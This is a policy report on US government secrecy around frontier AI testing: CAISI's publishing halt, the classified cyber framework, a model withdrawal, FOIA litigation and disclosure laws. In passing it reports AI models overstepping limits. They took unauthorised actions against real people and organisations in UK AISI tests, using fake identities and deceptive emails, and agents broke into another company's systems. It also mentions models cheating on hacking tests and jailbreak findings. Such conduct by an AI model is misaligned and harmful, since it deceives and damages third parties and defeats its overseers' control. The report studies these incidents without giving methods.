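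The ratio is rough, because NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation. Tests of three successive versions of a model might count as three evaluations but need only one report. CAISI may also have had good reason not to report on models that their developers never released.

Classification probably explains little of the gap. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its task, according to its NIST page, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Some of the 40 may have included classified work by other agencies, but most of the missing reports probably cover unclassified tests whose results CAISI, the developers or the administration preferred not to publish. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according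 to Transformer.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI continued to publish findings about named American models in 2026. In September, it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Its other posts that year covered cheating by models in its hacking tests, new ways of getting past safeguards, and whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

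The published hacking results include figures that outsiders can compare across models. In one exercise, a model attacks a simulated company network step by step. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a joint British and American assessment from the summer of 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four models with private weights had already completed the whole attack in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. The agencies warned that later steps take more work and specialist knowledge, so a model that gets twice as far has done more than twice the work.

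UK AISI has been more guarded about biology and chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers both subjects, but only as part of a summary of trends from two years of research on more than 30 systems. Trends help readers see how quickly a danger is growing, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular model was safe to release.

Outsiders largely have to infer UK AISI's reasons. A hacking score mostly serves as a warning to defenders to fix their systems quickly. People can't be protected against a pathogen the way software can be patched, so publishing a biological score may bring less benefit and more risk. However, Anthropic publishes scores and expert ratings for its own biological tests, so it is clearly possible to publish some results about a named model. NNSA could take a middle course similar to UK AISI's by reporting trends across models without naming them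 or revealing its questions.

Some of UK AISI's work also reaches the public through developers. Transformer found that Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI had about $15 million for the year. UK AISI had almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff, which may account for much of the difference in output. Funding can't explain why CAISI left finished evaluations unpublished, though a small team may not have time to write reports fit for the public.

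### The red-teaming study that went unpublished

The US government never officially published an October 2024 study in which about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Nothing about the study appears to have been secret. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an August 2025 WIRED investigation. The targets were a tool for making video avatars, a platform for building AI models, a product meant to protect AI systems from attack, and Meta's Llama model, and company representatives were present.

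The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when the researchers asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems leaked personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The exercise was also a trial of NIST's own guidelines for managing AI risks, and some of the risk categories proved too vague to use.

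The participants wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it. One participant noted in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that it was January 2025 by then and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

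This explanation comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the change of president may be only part of the reason. A former NIST employee told WIRED that it was already very difficult to get such studies published under President Biden. One participant suspected that the new administration's hostility to diversity programmes was the problem. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. The AI Action Plan later called for the same kind of red-teaming, which suggests that the administration did not object to the method itself.

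The study was carried out at a conference in front of the companies concerned, so it is very unlikely that the full report was withheld because it was classified. Outsiders know the main findings only because people talked to a journalist. Without the full report, other developers have no official list of the 139 methods to try on their own systems.

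## The 2026 halt to public reports and the undisclosed testing framework

In May 2026 the US government was expanding its AI model testing and still publishing some results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described that month's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. By mid-June, President Trump had ordered a classified testing process, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

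### The executive order of 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave three departments 60 days to set up a new system for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The departments were Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA).

The text published by the White House required the departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the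 model to other "trusted partners", which get it early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may get it considerably later. News reports usually describe the period as the 30 days before public release.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. It sets up no tests for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers.

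It also gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, a smaller role than before. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, Commerce led the unclassified cyber tests. Trump told the three departments to consult Commerce when designing the new system, but did not include it among the bodies the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

The order does not require anyone to publish test results. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government gets its access under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either. CAISI had published results because officials wanted it to, and they could decide to stop.

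### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading AI models. It cited "multiple people familiar with the matter", according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026).

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds, citing the Journal, that the instruction was to pause the reports while the government carried out the executive order, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction. According to the same account, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

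The White House did not publicly confirm or deny this. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Her reply did not make clear whether CAISI could still publish.

Later evidence supports the Journal's report. In a letter on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd relied on the Journal's article, so his letter is not independent confirmation. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, states as fact that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". By then, the White House had considered its framework complete for three months. If officials had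 meant to pause publication only until the new system was ready, they had either changed their minds or did not think it was ready.

The halt also sits awkwardly with the President's own instruction to CAISI, in 2025, to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

### Reports before and after June

CAISI published two reports on named models from December 2025 to May 2026, covering Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It appears to have published none on its own from June to November 2026, though the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 that summer is a partial exception.

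The main evidence for a deliberate halt is the reported instruction. The fall from two reports to none would prove little by itself, because there had already been a longer gap. By early December 2026, seven months had passed without a report since the one on DeepSeek V4, compared with nine months after the report on OpenAI's o1.

The count also shows that the halt mostly ended public reports on Chinese models, which included CAISI's scores for the American models it used for comparison.

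Developers continued to report publicly. Anthropic published detailed biological results in September and November, and developers also disclosed evidence about cyber risk, some of it embarrassing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security researchers described at a conference in August how the company's agents had coordinated before breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That week, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

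Companies also continued to cite government findings in their reports, but the government findings in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards that summer came from UK AISI, not CAISI.

UK AISI was also still publishing its own findings. In early August it disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute admitted that it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and that researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets.

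The public therefore lost only the American government's reports in June. Companies and the British government continued to publish findings about the same dangers, and sometimes about the same models.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

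Axios reports that both the benchmarking process and the threshold for a covered frontier model are classified. The order explicitly describes the benchmarking process as "classified", but it is less clear whether the departments must "determine the threshold" as part of that process or separately. They have published neither the process nor the threshold.

The order does not classify the framework, and the White House official didn't claim that it was classified. When asked about publication, the official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused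 to release key documents about it in the autumn.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people briefed at the August meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could include biological or nuclear weapons, but the order calls only for cyber tests, and Stanciuc (2026) also describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

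Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, developers have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log in detail who uses it, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own, which would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. If so, the public might well welcome this safeguard, but only unnamed sources have described it.

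The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Kimi and DeepSeek models in CAISI's last two reports. The NSA could still run its classified tests on them, because it doesn't need the developers' permission, but the framework doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

The table separates what the government has classified from what it has simply not published.

| Item | Classified? | Published? |
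|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for cyber capabilities | Yes, under the order | No |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Yes, according to Axios | No |
| Voluntary framework | Apparently not | No, but participants have described parts of it |
| Names of the trusted partners | Not under the order | No |
| CAISI's own evaluations | Mostly not | None since May, apart from the joint work on Kimi K3 |

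Most of the secrecy in the table is a policy choice. Classification covers the first two rows, and officials could publish much of the rest without declassifying anything.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only that week. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before letting them back on the market.

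The departments had until August to build the new testing system, so it can't have been the basis for the decision unless an early version was already in use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and reported that the apparent trigger was Amazon telling the government about a jailbreak. No formal testing process or agreed threshold was involved. The article also said it was hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked, since the administration had tried to ban Anthropic from government work less than four months earlier.

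The public had little information beyond Anthropic's own system card. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know what the jailbreak got the models to do, how reliably it worked, whether it also worked on competitors' models, and what Anthropic changed before its models came back. The decision would look like discrimination if the same technique worked on a rival product that stayed on sale, but a sudden withdrawal might have been justified if it worked only on Anthropic's models and produced working attacks on targets such as hospital networks. The government could have released much of this information after the repair with little risk of helping anyone repeat the attack.

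The legal basis was export control, which concerns who may receive a technology, so a published safety evaluation was not an obvious part of the process. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines the theory that making a model available to foreigners counts as exporting controlled technology. One problem with the theory is that the outputs in question don't exist until someone asks for them, so foreigners have only "potential access", which the Commerce Department's export bureau has said does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

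In June, the public saw a dramatic decision but could not connect it to any test. This was almost the opposite of the situation with NNSA's nuclear tests, where outsiders know that experts tested Claude but can't connect the tests to any release decision.

At this point, a CAISI report on the two models might have supported the government, by showing that the safeguards were weak, or Anthropic, by showing that they were no weaker than other companies'. But the Journal had reported the halt three days earlier.

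### UK AISI's access to new models

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, and concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had released all three on 22 September, so the British testers could no longer look for problems before customers used the models, although they could still examine the released versions.

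Officials gave two reasons. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The second reason makes some sense if a model can find unpatched security holes. But the companies were about to sell the models to the public, so it is harder to see how delaying a friendly government's testers by a few weeks would protect American networks. The claim about existing policy is difficult to check. UK AISI's findings appeared in the system cards for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so any earlier rule that the Americans should go first evidently left the British enough time to find vulnerabilities.

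On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Even so, the episode shows that the public's best remaining source of government evidence is vulnerable. UK AISI depends on American companies for access to models before release, and those companies have good reason to do what the White House asks. Kelly also notes that Anthropic had now failed to submit a model to the institute twice in a month, so company decisions can reduce British testing too. If Washington had kept the restriction, American policy would have reduced the published evidence from both governments.

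### Arguments over secret criteria

Officials have said little in public to defend keeping the tests secret, but there is a good case for it. A realistic hacking test may contain weaknesses in software that people still use, and publishing the test before anyone fixes them would help attackers. Attackers could also use detailed results to choose a model for each part of an attack. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold.

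The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models because of the first concern. The Frontier Model Forum reviews its nuclear research before releasing it for similar reasons. Senator Budd accepts part of the case. In the letter asking for CAISI's reports to continue, Budd praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign adversaries could steal AI technology or corrupt the data used to train models.

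These concerns justify keeping the test questions secret and delaying some of the results, but not keeping everything secret permanently. OpenAI described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them, and officials could do the same with many flaws found in classified tests.

The most detailed criticism of the new system is Iris Liu's objection, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

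Anthropic's biological planning trial set an upper threshold that no model could have reached. Readers can find that error because Anthropic published the numbers. If the NSA made a similar error in its threshold for covered frontier models, dangerous models might never be classed as covered, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, rather than asking the government to publish the tests. The Defense Department would appoint centres such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings, relevant experience and no need for developers' money. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would be an improvement, because experts outside the NSA could find errors without exposing any questions. But the research centres work under contract to the Defense Department,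 which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The public would also have to trust their verdict unless they published some of their reasoning.

Others object to the secrecy of the framework itself. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules are no way to regulate such an important technology. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies know them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, so that people can see and question what it does. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute usually argues for lighter regulation, but told Nolan that the administration seemed to be creating a "behind-closed-doors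 de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

Thierer has unlikely support from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, but a company that had watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market might reasonably not feel free to decline.

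Secret rules also affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that companies that officials did not brief might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

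Testing details may also be withheld from a developer's own staff. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that these employees have a right to know how the system works, although most of them have no security clearance. The people who build a model and its safeguards might then learn that it had crossed a threshold but not what the threshold was, much as Anthropic has had to work from NNSA's high-level metrics.

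The critics have the stronger case on the framework, because the government could publish its definitions, procedures and confidentiality terms without exposing any test questions. Their case for releasing the benchmarks is weaker, and few of them ask for that. Whether to publish individual results is the hardest question to settle. An exact score might help an attacker choose a model, but the government could still publish how many models it reviewed, how many it found to be covered, and whether any developer delayed a release or added safeguards as a result.

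### Explanations for the halt

Security is the most obvious explanation for the halt to CAISI's reports, but it accounts for secrecy about American models better than secrecy about Chinese ones. According to Gizmodo, the Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern would explain why officials wanted to control information about the strongest American models. It doesn't explain very well why they would stop CAISI from reporting that a Chinese model was eight months behind or had weaknesses that might discourage Americans from using it. Budd argued in the letter that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The UK government has similar worries but has not found it necessary to stop UK AISI from publishing.

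A struggle over who controls AI testing fits more of the evidence. The instruction came a week after Trump gave the lead to other agencies. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's story that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official mentioned coordination problems.

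A senior Commerce Department official, however, told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would have been in April. If this is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he helped to stop its reports, and the halt was not simply something one agency forced on another. But the official's department has an interest in making the change look voluntary.

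Weak leadership may have made the centre easier to control. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at only $10 million a year. These problems would have slowed its reports even without an instruction, but they can't fully explain the halt, because CAISI published the DeepSeek V4 report soon after the April firing.

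ABC News reports that some critics fear closer White House control could lead to CAISI's results being "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The unpublished red-teaming study from 2024 makes this fear understandable. But the administration showed little deference to Anthropic when it took two of the company's most important products off the market in the month of the halt, and OpenAI had just called for CAISI to be strengthened. Companies may still prefer a strong CAISI that reports to them in private.

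The most likely explanation is that the White House wanted control over testing and used real security concerns to justify keeping the results private. The new classified process and the halt to public reports came within a week of each other, and the Journal's sources linked them. This is much better evidence that classified testing displaced public reports than exists for NNSA's nuclear tests, where there were no public scores to lose. But the halt went further than classification required, because it also stopped reports on unclassified tests and on open models that the new framework excludes.

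## What information requests and disclosure laws have brought out

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. The main FOIA case about AI testing has revealed a few dates and names, but no test results. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to publish some of their safety evidence.

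### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the White House's testing framework on 7 August 2026, four days after an official declined to describe it. It sent nearly identical letters to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covers the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. It also covers the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July.

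The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". It had a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, although it received only 13 new ones that quarter (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The Treasury and the export control bureau did not respond in time to the group's request for faster handling.

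Protect Democracy sued all four and asked for a preliminary injunction on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would soon be out of date, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It contrasts the government's silence with what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organisations had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Those researchers could not know whether the government's framework tests for the same behaviour.

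Protect Democracy states that its lawsuit does not seek classified information, and the suit does not ask for the benchmarks or the threshold for a covered model. The group also did not sue the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered. Even if it won completely, the public would therefore get the rules for testing but not the results.

The first records came quickly, with the science office releasing 132 pages by 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described them as almost entirely redacted. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing about what the two discussed.

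On the same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. Protect Democracy apparently dropped its request for the names of the developers taking part.

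On 30 October ONCD, answering for all four defendants, refused to release anything in these categories. Protect Democracy has posted the refusal letter online. According to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and considered every page exempt. The Information reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Such agreements usually leave an agency free to claim exemptions, so the refusal was not necessarily a breach.

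The government took twelve weeks to refuse the FOIA request, which is fairly fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple request. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions were valid.

### What the list of withheld records reveals

When an agency withholds records in a lawsuit, it normally has to provide a list that describes each one and explains why it is exempt. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. ONCD's index is more informative than the 132 redacted pages.

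| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework is only seven pages long, and its date supports the White House's statement that it met its 1 August deadline. The government was already approving trusted partners at least five weeks earlier, before it had finished its rules for controlling access to models. In June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

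The only record the government cites in the index on the legal authority for the two programmes is the draft order, which includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index does not list a separate legal opinion, a list of statutes or any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Those terms may not exist in writing, or an agency outside the lawsuit may hold them.

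### Which exemptions apply

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions are relevant here. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to the records NNSA probably has of its tests on Claude.

| Exemption | What it protects | Claimed for the framework records | Likely use for NNSA's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information properly classified under an executive order | The framework and the partner emails | Lists of test questions and information about threats |
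| 3 | Information protected by another statute | The same records, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The partner emails, because the names come from confidential customer lists | Technical details that Anthropic supplied about its models |
| 5 | Privileged internal communications, including legal advice and discussion before a decision | The framework and the draft order | Draft assessments and perhaps the yearly reports to the President |

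The government's use of Exemption 1 for the framework is surprising, because a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Either the official spoke imprecisely, or someone classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official directs or takes part in the decision.

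Officials had also gone through the framework with several AI companies on 4 August. If the whole text was classified by then, the companies' representatives should have had security clearances. If they saw an unclassified version, it is hard to understand why the public can't see it too.

Exemption 3 also looks like a poor fit. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. Exemption 5 is a much stronger basis for withholding the draft order than the framework, because it protects discussion before a decision but generally not the rules an agency has adopted. The government also claims a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. A federal judge in Washington rejected that claim in 2013 for an unclassified presidential directive that officials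 had distributed widely within the government.

When an exemption applies to part of a record, the agency usually has to release the rest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has described the test as whether the exempt and non-exempt parts are "inextricably intertwined". It would be odd if all seven pages of the framework met that test, since people at the August briefings have described parts of it to journalists without obvious damage to security.

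But courts tend to defer to the government on national security. FOIA Advisor, a website that follows the case law, reports that a court upheld the use of Exemptions 1 and 3 in a ruling on proposals to add foreign companies to the export control bureau's restrictions list. The court also repeated its view that agencies need not separate out the harmless parts of records covered by Exemption 3. That may explain why the government has relied on the 2015 Act as well as on classification. Protect Democracy has good arguments for releasing the framework, but it could still lose.

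### Requesting NNSA's results on Claude

No request or lawsuit for NNSA's results on Claude appears to be public, although someone could have filed a request without announcing it.

A request for the full results would almost certainly fail. Exemption 3 would protect any Restricted Data in Claude's answers or the experts' grades, and Exemption 1 could cover much of the remaining test material.

A narrower request for the high-level metrics that NNSA gave Anthropic might have a better chance, because those metrics may not be classified. Exemption 4 covers information that the government obtains from a company, which doesn't obviously include scores that NNSA calculated itself. Exemption 5 is hard to use for documents an agency has already sent to an outside company. NNSA could still argue that the scores reveal confidential facts about Anthropic's product, or rely on a section of the Atomic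 Energy Act that protects some unclassified nuclear information.

A requester could also ask only for the names of the models NNSA tested and the test dates. Those facts would show whether NNSA tested Claude Opus 4 before its release and whether testing continued after the federal ban on Anthropic's products. NNSA might refuse to confirm or deny that it has records on a developer that has never announced an NNSA test of its models. Refusing would be harder with Anthropic, because a senior NNSA official has already discussed the work in public.

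### California's disclosure law

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover records that only Anthropic holds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to AI companies. Its main requirements cover frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require the company to use outside evaluators. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

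The law clearly covers nuclear weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from sources other than AI models. A developer could therefore ignore a model's ability to repeat a physics textbook, but not its ability to combine scattered facts into useful advice that nobody had published.

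The law allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information the company removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a similar rule, but the company can't change a state law as it could its own policy, for example by dropping nuclear weapons from the policy.

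### A developer whose only evidence is classified

Suppose a large developer runs no nuclear tests of its own. NNSA tests the developer's new model, reports that it found no serious concern, and shares two summary scores that the developer may not publish. The developer relies on these results to decide that the model is below the nuclear threshold in its framework.

A good report under the California law might read as follows:

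> We assessed whether this model could give expert-level help in building a nuclear weapon, relying on tests that the National Nuclear Security Administration ran before release on a version without safeguards. We concluded that the model is below our threshold. We have removed two summary scores to protect national security, and we have not seen the test questions or the model's graded answers.

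None of these sentences appears to contain Restricted Data. They tell the reader which version NNSA tested and when, what the company concluded, and what is missing. The reader still can't check whether the conclusion is right, but this would be a clear improvement on the nuclear paragraph in Anthropic's May 2025 system card.

The company could probably publish much less. The law requires summaries, and a company can write one so general that it needs no redactions, and so no explanation of them. "We assessed nuclear risk with government help and found it acceptable" might be enough. The company might also leave out NNSA's test, arguing that it was not an assessment under the company's own framework. But if the company has made no other nuclear assessment, it would have to explain how it was following a framework that covers nuclear risk.

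The duty to keep unredacted information would not help much either, because the company has only the two scores to keep. If California's Attorney General later suspected that the report was misleading, the full results would be on a federal network that state officials normally can't access. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that accurately repeated NNSA's verdict would therefore have a strong defence even if NNSA was wrong.

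Anthropic's September 2026 system card has no nuclear section, although Anthropic says its compliance framework covers nuclear threats. This doesn't prove a violation, because the law doesn't require the summary of the nuclear assessment to be in the system card, and Anthropic could publish it elsewhere. But under the law, outsiders have grounds to ask where the summary for this model is.

### New York and the European Union

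New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will add little to this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law follows California's approach to published frameworks, risk summaries and redactions, so the developer in the example could probably use the same report in both states.

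The future of both laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union separates what a developer tells the regulator from what it tells the public. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

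Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model and may redact it only where national security laws require it. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer has to publish only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards.

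In the example, European officials would therefore see everything except the most important part, the nuclear secrets, which NNSA is unlikely to share with the AI Office and the company doesn't have. The AI Office could accept the American verdict on trust or ask the company for evidence it can examine. Asking for evidence would also be more useful to the public, because the company would have to develop unclassified nuclear tests and could publish at least some of the results.

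### Bills in Congress

Congress could require the government to publish its findings, but the main proposals focus on making developers submit to tests. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary access in Trump's June order with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. Mandatory testing can be just as secret as voluntary testing.

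The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to NNSA's work. It would set up an Energy Department testing programme that includes classified tests, and bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they take part. Developers would receive formal reports on their own models. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on what the programme had learned.

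Legislators would learn something from the tests, which Biden's 2024 memorandum did not guarantee. The public would depend on what the department or Congress chose to release. A small amendment could require the department to publish unclassified totals every year. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

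## Public judgements by outsiders who have seen confidential evidence

Information requests and disclosure laws have not made the results of secret tests public, but an independent body can sometimes examine confidential evidence and publish its own conclusion. Readers still can't see the evidence, but the conclusion comes from someone other than the company or agency that produced the evidence.

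### METR's assessment of Anthropic

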